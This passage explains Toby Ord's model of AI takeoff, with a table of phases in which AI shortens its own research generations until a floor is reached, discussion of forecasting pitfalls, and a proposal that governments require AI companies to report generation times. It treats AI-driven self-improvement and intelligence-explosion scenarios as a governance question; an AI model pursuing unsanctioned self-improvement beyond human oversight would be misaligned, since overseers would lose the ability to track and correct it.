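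Forethought thinks that repeatedly improving a finished model, without a new main training run, could lead to a very fast takeoff. Ord's doubt about programs that only rewrite their surroundings doesn't fully apply, because further training changes the model itself. It is not yet known how far a model can improve before it needs a new main run. Depending on the answer, the minimum time per generation could fall from months to days.

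### Ord's phases of takeoff

Ord expects takeoff to go through several phases if generation times fall and then reach a floor. The last column applies these phases to Solomonoff's example with a three-month floor and room for a millionfold improvement.

| Phase | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research, and capability grows exponentially | One doubling every 24 months, before AI takes over |
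| 1 | AI does more of the research and shortens each generation, so the growth rate rises | Months 0 to 42 |
| 2 | Generations can't get any shorter, and growth is exponential again but much faster | From month 42, 16-fold a year |
| 3 | Capability approaches a limit and levels off | From about month 90 |

Phase 2 is exponential only if each generation still improves capability by the same proportion. If each one added a fixed amount, capability would grow in a straight line. The limit in phase 3 could be well below the best possible intelligence, for example because the AI lacks training data on some subjects.

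Extrapolating from phase 1 would lead a forecaster to expect infinite capability, while extrapolating from phase 0 would miss the takeoff. Forecasters therefore need to estimate the floor as well as the current growth rate. The choice of measure also matters. METR's time horizon could become infinite once an AI stopped failing at the kinds of task in the test, even if the AI still learned slowly or lacked creativity.

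Ord told Rob Wiblin in a July interview that AI improving itself probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion. But he doesn't find a minimum time per generation reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would still have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. These reports couldn't prove that an explosion was coming or rule one out, because the theorem depends on every future generation. They could still help outsiders distinguish larger gains per generation from shorter generations, which look the same on a graph of yearly progress.

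It would be better for the rule to measure a generation from the day a model starts work on its successor to the day the successor takes over the research, because the length of the final training run alone would leave out experiments and testing. If that time fell from twelve months to six and then to three, while the final run still took 90 days, the company could hardly go faster without shortening the run.
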